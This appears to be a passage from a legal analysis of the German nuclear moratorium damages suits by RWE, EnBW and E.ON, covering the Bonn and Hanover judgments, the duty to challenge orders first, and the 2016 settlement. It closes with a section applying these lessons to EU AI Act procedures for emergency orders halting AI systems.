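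EnBW's case for federal responsibility was at least as good as RWE's. Baden-Württemberg's ministry issued its largely copied order on the day the federal letter arrived, and wrote in the order that it was acting at the federal ministry's request and in coordination with it. These facts did not make the federal government liable to EnBW. The judges also criticised the state for simply adopting a decision that others had made, so its reliance on the federal government counted against the state.

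The Bonn judgment did not bind the court in Essen, where RWE had sued, and it did not settle what the two governments owed each other. If the Essen judges had followed it, RWE could have recovered money only from Hesse. The state would then have had to sue the federal government, relying on an unwritten promise and a letter that was not called an instruction.

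## Why EnBW and E.ON lost their damages claims

EnBW and E.ON lost because neither had challenged its shutdown order in court in 2011. Both companies obeyed the orders, let the deadline for a suit pass and claimed damages in 2014, after RWE had won its case. Section 839(3) of the Civil Code denies damages to a party that had no good excuse for failing to challenge the official act in court. The regional court in Bonn applied this rule to EnBW in April 2016, and the regional court in Hanover applied it to E.ON in July 2016.

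### The duty to challenge first

Someone who receives an unlawful order must try to have it stopped, and can claim damages only for the harm that remains. German lawyers call the forbidden alternative "dulde und liquidiere" (roughly, "put up with it and send the bill"), a phrase that Lang and Lang quote in their article on the Bonn case.

When the Civil Code took effect in 1900, section 839 made officials personally liable. The duty to challenge an official act before claiming damages protected them from people who stood by while their losses grew. The state later took over the liability and kept the defence. Today the usual justification is that a court should have the chance to stop an unlawful act before the loss builds up. In a 1981 case about gravel extraction, the Federal Constitutional Court similarly held that an owner who faces an unlawful expropriation must contest it and may not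 choose compensation instead.

For the defence to succeed, the injured party must have had a remedy. The courts read "remedy" broadly to include suits, applications for interim relief and even informal objections to the authority. In the moratorium cases, the remedy was an action for annulment. Durner (2012), in a model answer to a Bonn law exam based on the moratorium, explains that the operator can bring this action without first lodging an objection with the authority, because a state minister issued the order.

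The failure to use the remedy must also have been intentional or negligent. A layperson who relied on an official's wrong advice may have an excuse, but a power company with its own lawyers seldom will.

Finally, the remedy must have been able to prevent the harm. If it would have prevented only part of the loss, the claimant forfeits compensation only for that part. The state must prove all this because it relies on the defence.

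Once its conditions are met, section 839(3) is harsher than the ordinary law on contributory fault, which lets a court divide a loss between the parties. Slight negligence by the claimant defeats the entire claim, even if the official broke the law on purpose. Gerrit Niehaus's statement that his superiors in the federal environment ministry had knowingly drafted an unlawful order would therefore not have saved EnBW's or E.ON's claim.

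Parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, had already written in *„Moratorium“ zur Laufzeitverlängerung* (2011), finished on 4 April, that operators would have to challenge the orders in court or lose any claim to damages. It also cited press reports that EnBW, E.ON and a fourth operator, Vattenfall, did not intend to sue. If their orders carried the same one-month deadline as Hesse's, EnBW and E.ON still had more than a week to do so.

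### The Bonn judgment on EnBW

EnBW publicly declared that it would not contest the moratorium in court, but RWE's victories then prompted it to sue, according to Enerdata's *German court dismesses EnBW's claims over 2011 nuclear plant closure*. EnBW (2014) explained its decision in a December press release, saying that the central reasons for the Biblis rulings also applied to its reactors, that any claims would expire at the end of the year, and that company law required the board to look after its shareholders' interests. It filed the suit little more than a week before the claims would have expired.

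EnBW demanded 261,191,024.49 euros from the federal government and the state of Baden-Württemberg for the shutdown of Neckarwestheim 1 and Philippsburg 1. The claim covered the period from 16 and 17 March 2011, when the reactors went offline, to 6 August, when the phase-out law took effect.

On 6 April 2016 the Bonn Regional Court dismissed EnBW's damages claim. The federal government had not issued the order, so the case depended on whether Baden-Württemberg was liable. The court agreed with EnBW that the order was unlawful, but this finding weakened the company's claim. According to Lang and Lang, the court reasoned that a challenge would therefore probably have succeeded. A suit would also have suspended the order, so the reactors could have stayed on the grid and EnBW would have avoided the loss.

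EnBW lost because it did not challenge the order in court while doing so could still have helped. The order had long since become final, but that alone did not decide the case, because a civil court hearing a liability claim can examine whether an unchallenged order was lawful.

Wieland had argued that Hesse's mistakes were too obvious for a ministry's trained staff to miss. Obvious mistakes help to prove the state's fault, but a company's lawyers can spot them too. The more obvious the mistakes in EnBW's order were, the harder it was for the company to explain why it had not challenged the order. Deutsche Welle's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case* (2016) reported that the presiding judge, Stefan Bellin, also noted that EnBW had itself expressed doubts about the legality of the moratorium. Those doubts made it hard for the company to argue that it had trusted the ministry.

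The court also rejected fear of the public's reaction as an excuse for not suing. It held that the risk of losing customers or damaging the company's image was a matter of business policy and did not make a lawsuit an undue burden. On this view, EnBW had made a commercial choice in 2011, had kept any goodwill its cooperation earned, and could not pass the cost to the taxpayer three years later.

Separately, the court held that the order had not caused any losses after 16 June 2011, because it lasted only three months. Spread evenly over both reactors and the whole period, EnBW's claim comes to about 0.9 million euros per reactor per day, close to the estimate of 1 million that the research service had reported. At the 0.9 million rate, about 93 million euros, more than a third of the claim, concerned the seven weeks after the order expired. EnBW would not have recovered that part even if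 it had sued on the first day.

This part of the judgment is sound, although the order was a factual cause of the later losses, because the reactors would probably have kept running into the summer if they had never stopped. From 17 June the order no longer prevented a restart, and EnBW decided against one while parliament was preparing to close both plants permanently. Any loss from that decision belongs in the dispute over the phase-out law.

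### The Hanover judgment on E.ON

E.ON's claim was larger. Tagesschau's *Nuclear moratorium* (1 October 2014) reported that the company had sued in Hanover, where its nuclear subsidiary was based, over profits lost at Isar 1 in Bavaria and Unterweser in Lower Saxony. Fischer's *Court rules against Eon's damage claim* (2016) puts the sum at 382 million euros and names the two states and the federal government as defendants.

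E.ON gave two reasons for not suing in 2011. According to Der Westen's *Court* (2016), one was that politicians and the media were almost unanimous after Fukushima, and a company that kept its old reactors running would have been publicly condemned. E.ON said nobody could reasonably have expected it to sue in that atmosphere.

The other explanation was that a lawsuit would have been useless. E.ON argued that the courts would not have ruled within the three-month moratorium, and that the reactors would have been idle long enough to cause similar losses anyway.

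The Hanover Regional Court dismissed E.ON's suit on 4 July 2016. According to Der Westen, the judges wrote that E.ON would only have had to continue its ordinary business, by keeping the reactors running or restarting them at once. E.ON held valid operating licences, and challenging the orders in court would have suspended them. The judges also noted that E.ON itself had argued that German plants were safer than Japanese ones, if only because no tsunami threatened them. Nuclear power had been controversial long before Fukushima, so the company had faced hostility before.

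The newspaper's reporter, Jacob Schlandt, found it unusual that E.ON had lost because it had not been ruthless enough, since courts and commentators more often criticise nuclear companies for ignoring public opinion.

RWE faced the same politicians and press coverage as E.ON and filed a suit within two weeks, which is the best evidence against E.ON's claim that it could not have sued. But RWE did not restart Biblis A, so its example shows only that a large utility could bear the publicity of a lawsuit. The Hanover court described a greater burden, because E.ON would have had to run two reactors after the chancellor and five premiers had told the public that the reactors were going offline.

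The defendants had also helped create the pressure, which is uncomfortable. The governments announced the closures as settled before any state had issued an order, then relied in court on the company's failure to resist. Still, the judges were right not to accept public hostility as an excuse. Almost any company in a disputed industry could claim it, and the exception would mostly benefit large firms that can easily afford to sue. E.ON could have sued and explained that it was only protecting its rights.

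E.ON's second explanation, the length of the proceedings, deserved a fuller answer than the one reported. The judges said that a suit would have suspended the orders, which is true unless the authorities order immediate enforcement. The length of the proceedings would have mattered only if the authorities had taken that step, because otherwise filing the suit would have been enough and E.ON would not have needed a judgment.

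E.ON had a month to appeal to the higher regional court, and a spokeswoman said the company was examining this option. An appeal had little chance on the question of public pressure, on which two courts had now agreed. It had a better chance on the question of how the authorities would have responded to a suit.

### What a suit would have achieved

There is good evidence that the authorities would have tried to keep the reactors offline. In April 2011 Hesse's ministry threatened RWE with immediate enforcement, and the federal ministry recommended that the states use it if necessary. Neither Bavaria nor Lower Saxony had an obvious reason to be more lenient with E.ON.

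Even with immediate enforcement, E.ON could have asked the administrative court to restore the suspensive effect of its suit. The duty to challenge an order before claiming damages also covers this kind of application. The court decides in summary proceedings. If the order is plainly unlawful, the application succeeds, because the public has no interest in enforcing such an order. If the outcome of the suit is open, the court weighs the consequences of wrongly granting the application against those of wrongly refusing it.

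The amount a suit would have saved depends on these steps. For example, a hypothetical reactor might lose 1 million euros a day under a 92-day order, with its operator suing after a week. The figures exclude restart time.

| After the suit | Days offline | Loss averted |
|---|---|---|
| The authority does nothing | 7 | 85 million euros |
| The authority orders immediate enforcement, and the court restores suspensive effect after four weeks | 35 | 57 million euros |
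| The authority orders immediate enforcement, and the court leaves it in place | 92 | None |

If the operator never sues, the duty to challenge the order first should reduce its damages only by the amount in the last column. If the other conditions of liability were met, the state would still owe 35 million euros in the second case and the full damages in the third.

The Bonn and Hanover courts rejected the companies' claims in full. To reach that result, a court has to assume the first case and also that the company would have sued at once instead of after a week. This is strict but not absurd, because the governments had named the reactors on 15 March, a day or more before the orders arrived, and the suit itself could be very short.

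The assumption that the authorities would have done nothing is harder to defend. Lynch, a journalist at the trade service Industrial Info, quotes a Bonn court statement that a legal challenge "would have had a postponing effect". Lang and Lang's summary of the court's press release also gives the general rule on suspensive effect and doesn't mention immediate enforcement. Judging by its reported reasons, the Hanover court took suspensive effect for granted too. The state has to prove that a suit would have prevented the loss, so the courts should have asked what the ministries would have done next and how an administrative court ought to have responded.

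The states could reasonably answer that a ministry would have struggled to justify immediate enforcement when it had identified no particular danger at a plant. The orders also had defects, such as the failure to exercise discretion, that a judge could see without expert evidence about earthquakes.

But the law looked less settled in March 2011 than it did after the Biblis judgments. A judge who was unsure whether a suspicion of danger was enough to justify a shutdown would have had to weigh the possible harm to residents against three months of lost profit, while reactors in Japan were still out of control. Many judges would have left the plants off. E.ON would probably have obtained interim relief in the end, because the failure to exercise discretion did not depend on that question. But it is doubtful that relief would have come quickly enough to avoid the entire loss.

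EnBW and E.ON probably deserved to lose most of their claims, though perhaps not all. They declined to use the one remedy that would have shown whether the authorities meant to enforce the orders, so it is hard to sympathise with their argument that it would have failed. But the law requires the state to prove that the remedy would have worked. General statements about suspensive effect do not prove this for orders that at least one ministry had already said it would enforce.

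### What the rule rewards

A company that receives a legally doubtful order in an emergency should sue before discussing it with the authorities. A suit costs little compared with the loss, and the company can still cooperate in practice. It cannot rely on a competitor to sue instead. In 2014 EnBW relied on judgments that RWE had won, which could show that the orders were unlawful but could not make up for EnBW's failure to sue.

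Boards also have a legal reason to sue. Kommission Lagerung hoch radioaktiver Abfallstoffe's *Protokoll der 1. Sitzung der ad-hoc-Arbeitsgruppe EVU-Klagen* (2015) records a May 2015 discussion of the operators' lawsuits by a working group of the commission advising on Germany's search for a nuclear waste repository. Gerd Jäger, who presented the operators' position, said that section 93 of the Stock Corporation Act obliges directors to protect the company's assets, and he applied this to the moratorium suits as well. Priska Hinz, by then Hesse's environment minister, was unconvinced and asked why the companies wanted taxpayers' money now that they had to shut their plants.

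Jäger's argument is awkward for the boards that did nothing in 2011, because the duty already existed then. Lang and Lang point out that managers who leave an unlawful order unchallenged, at a cost of 261 million euros, normally need a sound justification or may face claims themselves. The directors would have had a defence under Section 93, which protects a business decision that a board makes on adequate information and reasonably believes to be good for the company. In March 2011 a board could believe that public goodwill, or better relations with a government about to rewrite the nuclear law, was worth more than three months of profit. But this defence treats inaction as a commercial choice, and according to the Bonn court, the company must bear the cost of such a choice.

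EnBW had weaker incentives to seek damages. State and municipal bodies in Baden-Württemberg controlled the company, so the state had a financial interest on both sides of the lawsuit. Any compensation would have been public money paid to a largely public company.

The rule also has drawbacks for the public. In an emergency, a supervisory authority wants operators to switch off when it asks and argue about the law afterwards. Under Section 839(3), an operator that does this without filing a suit can lose its damages claim, but filing one suspends the order. If the danger is real, the authority must then order immediate enforcement, which it can do within hours if it has its reasons ready. The Hanover court's advice to keep the reactors running is more troubling, because an operator that follows it to preserve its damages claim will sometimes be wrong about the danger.

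Under this rule, a ministry that doubts its own order runs less financial risk if it leaves out immediate enforcement and relies on public pressure to keep the plant shut. The company can suspend such an order by suing, so if it does not sue, the loss is its own fault. If the authority orders immediate enforcement from the start, the company has a much better argument that a suit would not have prevented the loss. The rule's drafters can hardly have intended this effect, and there is no sign that the ministries planned it in 2011. But EnBW and E.ON had claimed about 643 million of the 880 million euros at stake, and at first instance the states owed them nothing.

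This gives a ministry a reason to issue legally weak orders to companies that are afraid to sue. The duty to challenge an order first is still better than having no such duty, because a company could then let losses build up for months and charge the state for losses that an early court decision would have limited. An operator can also cooperate and still protect its claim. It can file a suit, tell the authority in writing that it will stay offline for a fixed time without accepting the order, and ask for an agreement on who bears the loss.

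## RWE's damages claim and how the suits ended

RWE had the best damages claim of the three operators because it had challenged its shutdown orders in 2011 and won. But it also left Biblis A idle after its suit freed it to restart the reactor. The regional court in Essen never ruled on the claim. In December 2016 the operators announced they would withdraw all the moratorium suits as part of a settlement over the cost of nuclear waste.

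### Two suits, three years apart

RWE sued for damages in Essen on 25 August 2014, as ABC Online's *Bone of contention Biblis* (2014) reported the same day. Its earlier suit, filed on 1 April 2011, asked the administrative court in Kassel only to annul the two orders. Some press reports confuse the two suits. In April 2016 Deutsche Welle reported that RWE had lodged its claim for 235 million euros immediately after the moratorium began. Fischer correctly writes that RWE "filed a case" in April 2011, but the article is about damages, so a reader could easily mistake that case for a damages claim.

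The mistake matters because it suggests that demanding money early put RWE in a better position. E.ON filed its damages suit only about five weeks after RWE, and EnBW only four months after RWE. Unlike RWE, they had not challenged the orders in 2011.

When RWE filed the damages suit, it said it was protecting the property of the company and its shareholders but did not name a sum. That autumn, the federal government put the claim at 235 million euros in its answer to a Green member of parliament, which appears in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailauflistung der einzelnen Verfahren* (2014). According to Clean Energy Wire, the claim covered lost profit and extra costs during the three months.

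Hesse's environment ministry replied that the federal government should pay any damages. Siegfried de Witt had represented the state in Kassel, but in Essen it used the firm Raue LLP, which also defended Bavaria against E.ON.

The parties to RWE's suit were exchanging written pleadings in the autumn of 2014, and the case was still pending in May 2015. Unnamed sources cited by Deutsche Welle in April 2016 thought RWE had a fair chance of settling with the government for a smaller sum. EnBW had just lost in Bonn, and E.ON would soon lose in Hanover.

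### What RWE had that the others lacked

RWE had final judgments that the orders were unlawful, so Hesse could no longer dispute this. It had also sued within the deadline, which met the duty to challenge the orders before claiming damages, at least in the ordinary sense. Its claim against the federal government was weaker, because the Bonn court had ruled in EnBW's case that the federal government was not liable for an order it had not issued.

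RWE also had good evidence of how the authorities would have reacted to a restart. The Hessian state parliament's committee of inquiry found it in the ministries' files. On 30 March 2011, after press reports that the operators might sue, Hesse wrote to the federal environment ministry to ask how the states should respond and what legal reasons they should give. Lower Saxony sent almost the same letter a day later.

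Gerald Hennenhöfer, the federal ministry's head of reactor safety, answered on 31 March with reasons for immediate enforcement. Gerrit Niehaus had drafted the letter, and the minister, Norbert Röttgen, had approved it with small changes. The letter argued that an accident was unlikely but could cause extreme damage, so the public had an interest in removing the risk at once while experts examined the plants. It added that the Reactor Safety Commission had agreed on a work programme the day before and would have results by May, so the burden on the operators would be brief.

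When RWE sued the next day, Günther Veit of Hesse's nuclear department drafted an order for immediate enforcement that repeated these reasons almost word for word, but the ministry did not send it. Guntram Finke, the head of the department, wrote in a note to his minister at 14:22 that Hennenhöfer had telephoned and advised waiting until RWE prepared to restart. According to the note, Röttgen considered RWE's behaviour politically significant and wanted the company to take its own position first.

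Hesse therefore had an order ready that it could have issued within hours, and it had warned RWE of this in its letter of 1 April. The Bonn and Hanover courts seem to have assumed that a suit would have kept EnBW's and E.ON's reactors running. But Hesse could hardly have argued in Essen that it would have let Biblis A run.

These documents might also have helped RWE against the federal government, since federal officials had written the reasons for immediate enforcement and advised on its timing. Röttgen told the committee that this was ordinary political coordination and that the states had remained free to decide. Finke disagreed, saying it was only logical that the federal ministry had supplied the reasons, because an official who could not justify the order itself was even less able to justify its urgency.

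That remark supports RWE's view that enforcement would also have been unlawful. But it is awkward for RWE as well, because it suggests that the company could have persuaded a court to lift an order for immediate enforcement if it had forced the ministry to issue one.

### The reactor that RWE did not restart

From 1 April, no enforceable order kept Biblis A off the grid, so Hesse could argue that RWE had caused most of the loss itself.

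RWE had used the remedy that the law required, so the argument that it should have restarted the plant fits better under section 254 of the Civil Code, the rule on contributory fault, which also covers an injured party that fails to limit its loss. EnBW and E.ON lost their entire claims because they had not challenged their shutdown orders in court. RWE could have lost part of its claim for not restarting and recovered the rest, although a strict court might have held that the order caused no further loss after 1 April.

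RWE's best answer was that the ministry's letter of 1 April was itself an official act. If the order was unlawful, a threat to enforce it was probably unlawful too, and the company should not have to spend money heating up a reactor that the state had said it would stop. Jürgen Großmann, RWE's chief executive at the time, made the economic part of this argument to the committee.

The weakness of this answer is that RWE could easily have tested the threat by giving notice of a restart. If the ministry had done nothing, the reactor would have run. If the ministry had ordered immediate enforcement, RWE could have gone back to the Kassel court for interim relief. Even if RWE had lost there, it would have had clear proof that the state had kept the reactor off. With up to a million euros a day at stake, that proof was worth a few days of preparation.

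RWE's conduct that spring leaves unclear whether it wanted to run the reactor. In their note of 11 May, Hesse's officials recorded that the company had avoided the usual preparations for an overhaul. Those preparations would have made a quick start harder. But RWE had suspended most of its work on safety upgrades on 18 March and had broken off the talks about the June overhaul. The officials described its attitude as wait-and-see.

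The two Spiegel Online articles that the committee quoted offered explanations for this. One said RWE wanted an order for immediate enforcement so that it could justify the idle reactor to its shareholders. The other said Hesse was reluctant to issue one because the state would be fully liable if RWE later won damages. The ministry's files show only the federal advice to wait, so the second claim remains a journalist's interpretation. But it fits the events, since both sides were content for Biblis A to stay off and neither wanted to take responsibility for the decision.

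When the committee asked Großmann why RWE had taken two weeks to sue, he said the company had nothing to lose by waiting because it was clear that it was not allowed to restart. However, the ban on restarting applied only until RWE filed its suit.

### The letters of June 2011

The two sides faced the same problem again in June, when the orders were about to expire. On 30 May Röttgen had announced that the seven oldest reactors and an eighth, Krümmel, would not return to the grid. The cabinet approved the plan on 6 June, but the law closing the reactors took effect only on 6 August. In the seven weeks between 18 June and that date, no order or statute would stop RWE from producing power at Biblis. Röttgen later told the committee that the reactors could probably have run in that period.

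On the day of the cabinet decision, Großmann asked Volker Bouffier, Hesse's premier, for a letter confirming that the state would prevent a restart of Biblis B. He wrote that RWE could restart the reactor on 15 June and that Ronald Pofalla, the head of the chancellery, had promised him written notice by then.

Pofalla denied promising anything and told the committee he had no power over nuclear supervision. The two men and their partners had met for dinner in Hamburg on 7 May. Pofalla remembered discussing grid stability but thought they had not talked about Biblis.

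Bouffier was in the United States when the letter arrived, so the environment ministry drafted a reply and his office revised it. The draft said that RWE had a "formal right" to restart. Karin Gätcke, who ran the premier's office, had the word "formal" removed because RWE simply had the right. She also changed a statement that Hesse would stop a restart in consultation with the federal environment ministry. The final letter said that Hesse would act against a restart "also on behalf of" that ministry.

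Bouffier sent the reply on 13 June. He wrote that he assumed RWE would not use its right to restart Biblis B, in the interest of good relations with the Hessian authorities. He added that the state's nuclear supervisors would act against RWE if it considered a restart.

Großmann said this gave him legal certainty. Bouffier and Gätcke called the letter purely political, since a premier cannot issue orders under the Atomic Energy Act. Röttgen said there had been no agreement to block a restart, and that the state cannot act against a company for exercising a right. He was sure he had never seen the letter, although the Hessian ministry had forwarded it to him on 15 June.

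The television programme Monitor suspected that the three men had arranged the exchange of letters to help RWE win damages. All three denied it. The letters would have been of limited use for that purpose, because they concerned what would happen to Biblis B after the shutdown order had expired. When EnBW claimed losses from the period after its own shutdown order had expired, the Bonn court held that the order had not caused them.

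A separate claim based on Bouffier's letter would have required RWE to have a reactor that was able to run. RWE would have had to argue that Bouffier had threatened it without any legal basis and so kept it from producing power until August, but Biblis A went into its planned overhaul on 18 June and Biblis B had not finished its own.

In mid-April, after suing, RWE extended the overhaul schedule for Biblis B from 22 May to 15 June, the date the committee described as the end of the moratorium. Then a seal failed on a pump that cools the reactor after shutdown, and building work fell behind. On 16 June RWE announced that it would not restart the reactor after the overhaul, partly out of regard for the politicians' wishes. In August it still lacked permits it needed to finish the work.

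The ministry did not declare the overhaul complete until 26 January 2012, and the committee concluded that RWE could not have operated Biblis B before then. The date alone is weak evidence, because nobody had a reason to hurry once parliament had closed the plant. RWE could also argue that it extended the schedule in April only because the shutdown order had removed any need for speed. That plausibly explains the first delay, but not the failed seal.

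The letters were more useful as evidence about Biblis A. They show that the state was still threatening to act against a restart ten weeks after its first warning, which makes it more likely that the first warning was serious.

### What the orders could have cost RWE

The size of RWE's claim is hard to explain. If the overhauls had gone to plan, the order would have stopped production for 91 days at Biblis A, from the evening of 18 March to 17 June, and for 27 days at Biblis B, from 22 May to 18 June. With gross capacities of about 1,200 and 1,300 megawatts, the reactors would have generated about 3.5 million megawatt-hours in that time, so RWE's claim comes to 68 euros per megawatt-hour.

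Gross capacity includes the electricity a plant uses itself and cannot sell. Using the net capacities, 1,167 megawatts for Biblis A and 1,240 for Biblis B, reduces the lost output to 3.35 million megawatt-hours and raises the claim to 70 euros per megawatt-hour. Wholesale electricity in Germany cost roughly 50 to 60 euros per megawatt-hour that spring. The table uses 55 euros and assumes the reactors would have run at full power without interruption.

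| Lost production | Net output | Market value | Claim per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biblis A for 91 days | 2.55 million MWh | 140 million euros | 92 euros |
| Biblis A for 91 days and Biblis B for 27 days | 3.35 million MWh | 184 million euros | 70 euros |
| Biblis A for 91 days and Biblis B from 22 May to 6 August | 4.81 million MWh | 265 million euros | 49 euros |

The first row is the most realistic because Biblis B was not ready to run. On that basis, RWE claimed 95 million euros more than the electricity was worth, even before a court subtracted the cost of the unburned fuel. At the press estimate of about a million euros a day, the loss at Biblis A comes to only 91 million euros.

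Advance sales do not explain the gap. RWE may have sold much of the electricity in advance, as power companies usually do, but it would then have had to buy replacement power at about the same market price. The extra costs that Clean Energy Wire mentions might explain part of the gap.

RWE may instead have counted losses at Biblis B up to 6 August, when the phase-out law took effect, as EnBW did for its own reactors. RWE's claim would then come to 49 euros per megawatt-hour, close to the roughly 46 euros that the same calculation gives for EnBW. This is only a guess, and it conflicts with Clean Energy Wire's statement that RWE claimed for three months. If it is right, a court that followed the Bonn judgment would have rejected the part of the claim for losses after 18 June.

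The date of RWE's suit, 1 April, matters even more. At 55 euros per megawatt-hour, Biblis A lost about 22 million euros' worth of production in the two weeks before that date and 119 million euros' worth afterwards. RWE had a strong claim to the first amount, because a company needs some time to prepare a suit. Its claim to the second depended on how far the judges in Essen blamed it for leaving the reactor idle. If they had blamed RWE for all of that loss, it would have recovered less than a tenth of what it asked for.

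A settlement for much less than 235 million euros, which Deutsche Welle's sources thought possible, would therefore have been reasonable for both sides.

### The settlement over nuclear waste

On 9 December 2016 the operators wrote to three parliamentary groups in the Bundestag. In *Atomkraftbetreiber kündigen Klagerücknahmen an*, Vogt and Heil (2016) welcomed the letters on behalf of the Social Democrats. The companies promised to withdraw their suits over nuclear waste and said they would also withdraw the moratorium suits. They had already withdrawn several suits for access to official documents. Most of these were valued at only about 5,000 euros each, but at least one, in Schleswig-Holstein, had sought papers about the moratorium.

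The letters went to the Christian Democrats, the Social Democrats and the Greens, who were about to pass a law on paying for nuclear waste. The law followed a government commission's April 2016 recommendations. Fischer reported that under these recommendations, the operators would pay 23.3 billion euros into a fund for storing and disposing of the waste, and would still have to dismantle their plants at their own expense. In return, the state would take over the remaining financial risk of the waste. Vogt and Heil wrote that the operators were following the commission's recommendations by withdrawing the suits, and expected parliament to finish the law the following week.

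In May 2015 the operators' representative, Gerd Jäger, told the working group of the Kommission Lagerung hoch radioaktiver Abfallstoffe that the moratorium suits had nothing to do with the search for a waste repository and did not hinder it. The Green politician Oliver Krischer said in March 2016 that the companies were using their constitutional complaints to gain concessions on the cost of waste. The moratorium suits did end as part of a bargain over that cost. That does not mean the companies filed them for this purpose, because EnBW, at least, sued when the statute of limitations was about to bar its claim.

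RWE might have won part of its claim, but even the full 235 million euros was small compared with an open-ended liability for nuclear waste, which probably explains why it gave the claim up. EnBW and E.ON had less to give up, since they had already lost at first instance. They could withdraw their suits only if the cases were still pending, so the announcement suggests that both had appealed.

According to Ludwigs's *Die Neuordnung der Verantwortung in der kerntechnischen Entsorgung*, the waste act is dated 27 January 2017 but did not enter into force until 16 June. The federal government also concluded a contract, the *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag*, with five energy companies, their subsidiaries and the city of Munich. Hesse and the other three states that the operators had sued over the moratorium were not parties to it.

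To end its lawsuit, each company had to declare its withdrawal to the court hearing its case, because the letters of December 2016 were not enough. It is unclear when each company did so. A withdrawal leaves the claim undecided, so under German civil procedure a claimant may in principle sue again, unless it has waived the claim or waited too long.

The operators continued their more valuable disputes, although Vogt and Heil urged them to end the remaining cases in Germany and before international arbitrators as well. These cases included suits against a tax on nuclear fuel and the 4.7 billion euro arbitration claim that the Swedish company Vattenfall had brought over the phase-out. In 2017 the Federal Constitutional Court declared the tax void, and the state had to refund more than six billion euros, about seven times what the operators had claimed over the moratorium.

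### What the state paid

There is no sign that any government paid damages for the moratorium or that a higher civil court ruled on the claims. The judgments from Bonn and Hanover are the only known ones on whether the state owed the operators money.

RWE later received compensation for the accelerated nuclear phase-out, not for the 2011 orders. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021) carried out the Constitutional Court's 2016 ruling on the phase-out law. This compensation is easy to confuse with the moratorium claims because RWE's share was 880 million euros, the same as the total that the three operators had once claimed over the moratorium.

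Hesse did have to pay for losing in Kassel and Leipzig. Schmitt, Gremmels and colleagues, in *Gerichts- und Anwaltskosten aus den Biblis-Urteilen*, asked the state government for the figures on behalf of the Social Democrats. Priska Hinz, the environment minister, answered in February 2014:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Court fees for both cases in both courts | 1,097,472 euros |
| Hesse's own lawyers | 958,193.70 euros |
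| RWE's lawyers (the ministry's estimate) | 958,193.70 euros |

The total stayed at about three million euros because German law caps the case value used to calculate court fees at 30 million euros. De Witt's advice on 17 and 18 March 2011, before the orders went out, cost another 1,090.84 euros.

RWE had risked little by suing. If it had lost, it would have owed roughly the same three million euros, a little over one per cent of its later damages claim.

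Hinz wrote that Hesse would have to examine whether the federal government should bear these costs under Article 104a(2) of the Basic Law. The state's chances were doubtful, because Article 104a(5) makes each government pay the administrative expenses of its own authorities, and a court could well count legal fees among them.

In the damages suits, by contrast, the usual rule is that a claimant who withdraws pays both sides' costs unless the parties agree otherwise. Under that rule, RWE would have had to pay the lawyers for Hesse and the federal government in the Essen case, as well as a court fee, which falls by two thirds if the claimant withdraws before the oral hearing ends. Settlements often depart from this rule, and it is not clear whether this one did.

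## What the rulings imply for emergency orders to halt AI systems

A government that wants to switch off an AI model after an alarming incident is in a similar position to Hesse's environment ministry in March 2011. It cannot rule out serious harm, it thinks it has little time, and the company may not have broken any rule. The EU's power to have a general-purpose model withdrawn began to apply in August 2026. The US government had used another method to get models withdrawn in June. The German judges were ruling on reactors, so what follows is an inference from their judgments that no court has to draw.

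### Five questions for an emergency halt

The errors that lost Hesse its case, and the omission that lost EnBW and E.ON theirs, lead to five questions:

1. Is the danger tied to the system that the authority is halting? Hesse cited events in Japan and named no weakness at Biblis.
2. Did the competent authority decide for itself? Hesse's ministry relied on a decision by the federal government and the state premiers, who had no power to make it.
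3. Did the authority hear the operator first? If not, did it have a good reason, and did it hold the hearing afterwards?
4. Did it consider milder measures and a shorter halt?
5. Does the order bind the operator while a court is considering it? RWE's suit suspended Hesse's order, and EnBW and E.ON lost their damages claims because they had not sued.

The question about the hearing has the firmest support, because the Federal Administrative Court let the Biblis judgments stand on that ground. The questions about danger, discretion and milder measures come from the Hessian court, although the regional court in Bonn agreed with it about the danger and about the authority adopting another body's decision. The last question helps determine who bears the loss if the authority was wrong. It does not test whether the order is lawful, since an order that binds at once can be lawful.

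### What EU law allows

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems, such as a program that screens job applicants, separately from the general-purpose models that many of them run on. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, supervise most systems, while the European Commission supervises the models through its AI Office.

The main provision for systems is Article 79. As enacted in 2024, it requires a national authority to evaluate a system if the authority has sufficient reason to think it presents a risk. If the system breaches the Act, the authority tells the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator does not act, the authority can impose a ban or a recall itself. Under Article 82, it can demand measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous, which is roughly how the German governments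 saw Biblis. Both articles require an evaluation of the particular system, and Hesse never carried one out for Biblis.

The Commission's power over models is looser. *Article 93*, as reproduced on the European Commission's website, lets it request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. A request for withdrawal need only be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, the article requires less evidence for requesting a withdrawal than for requesting a safety fix. The EU courts would probably not accept that, because the principle of proportionality binds the Commission too, but the wording makes it easier to issue the kind of thinly reasoned order that failed in Hesse.

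The word "request" in Article 93 could also cause trouble. Hesse and the federal government argued for years over whether a letter that began its demands with "we ask you" was binding. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores an Article 93 request, so the provider needs to know at once whether it has received a decision it can challenge in court.

The right to a hearing comes from Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and give the company at least 10 working days to comment before taking it. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Article 79 of the AI Act applies this rule to orders against AI systems, and Article 94 extends it to model providers, with the necessary adjustments.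 Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the recital that explains this extension.

This rule is stricter than the German one that Hesse broke. German law lets an authority repair an unlawful failure to hold a hearing by holding one later, but EU law requires the later hearing even when the authority was right to act first. An authority that never held one, like Hesse's ministry, would breach Article 18 however urgent the danger had been.

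The industry association CCIA Europe thought the Commission was about to weaken this protection. Its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) objected to a draft regulation that would have let the Commission order interim measures against model providers. The association argued that the AI Act grants no such power over models and that the draft gave providers no right to be heard. The second argument is weaker, because providers have that right under Article 94, and an implementing regulation ranks below the Act, so the draft could not have removed the right by omitting it. The final regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It lets providers comment in writing on the Commission's preliminary findings before the Commission imposes a fine, according to its recitals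 on EUR-Lex.

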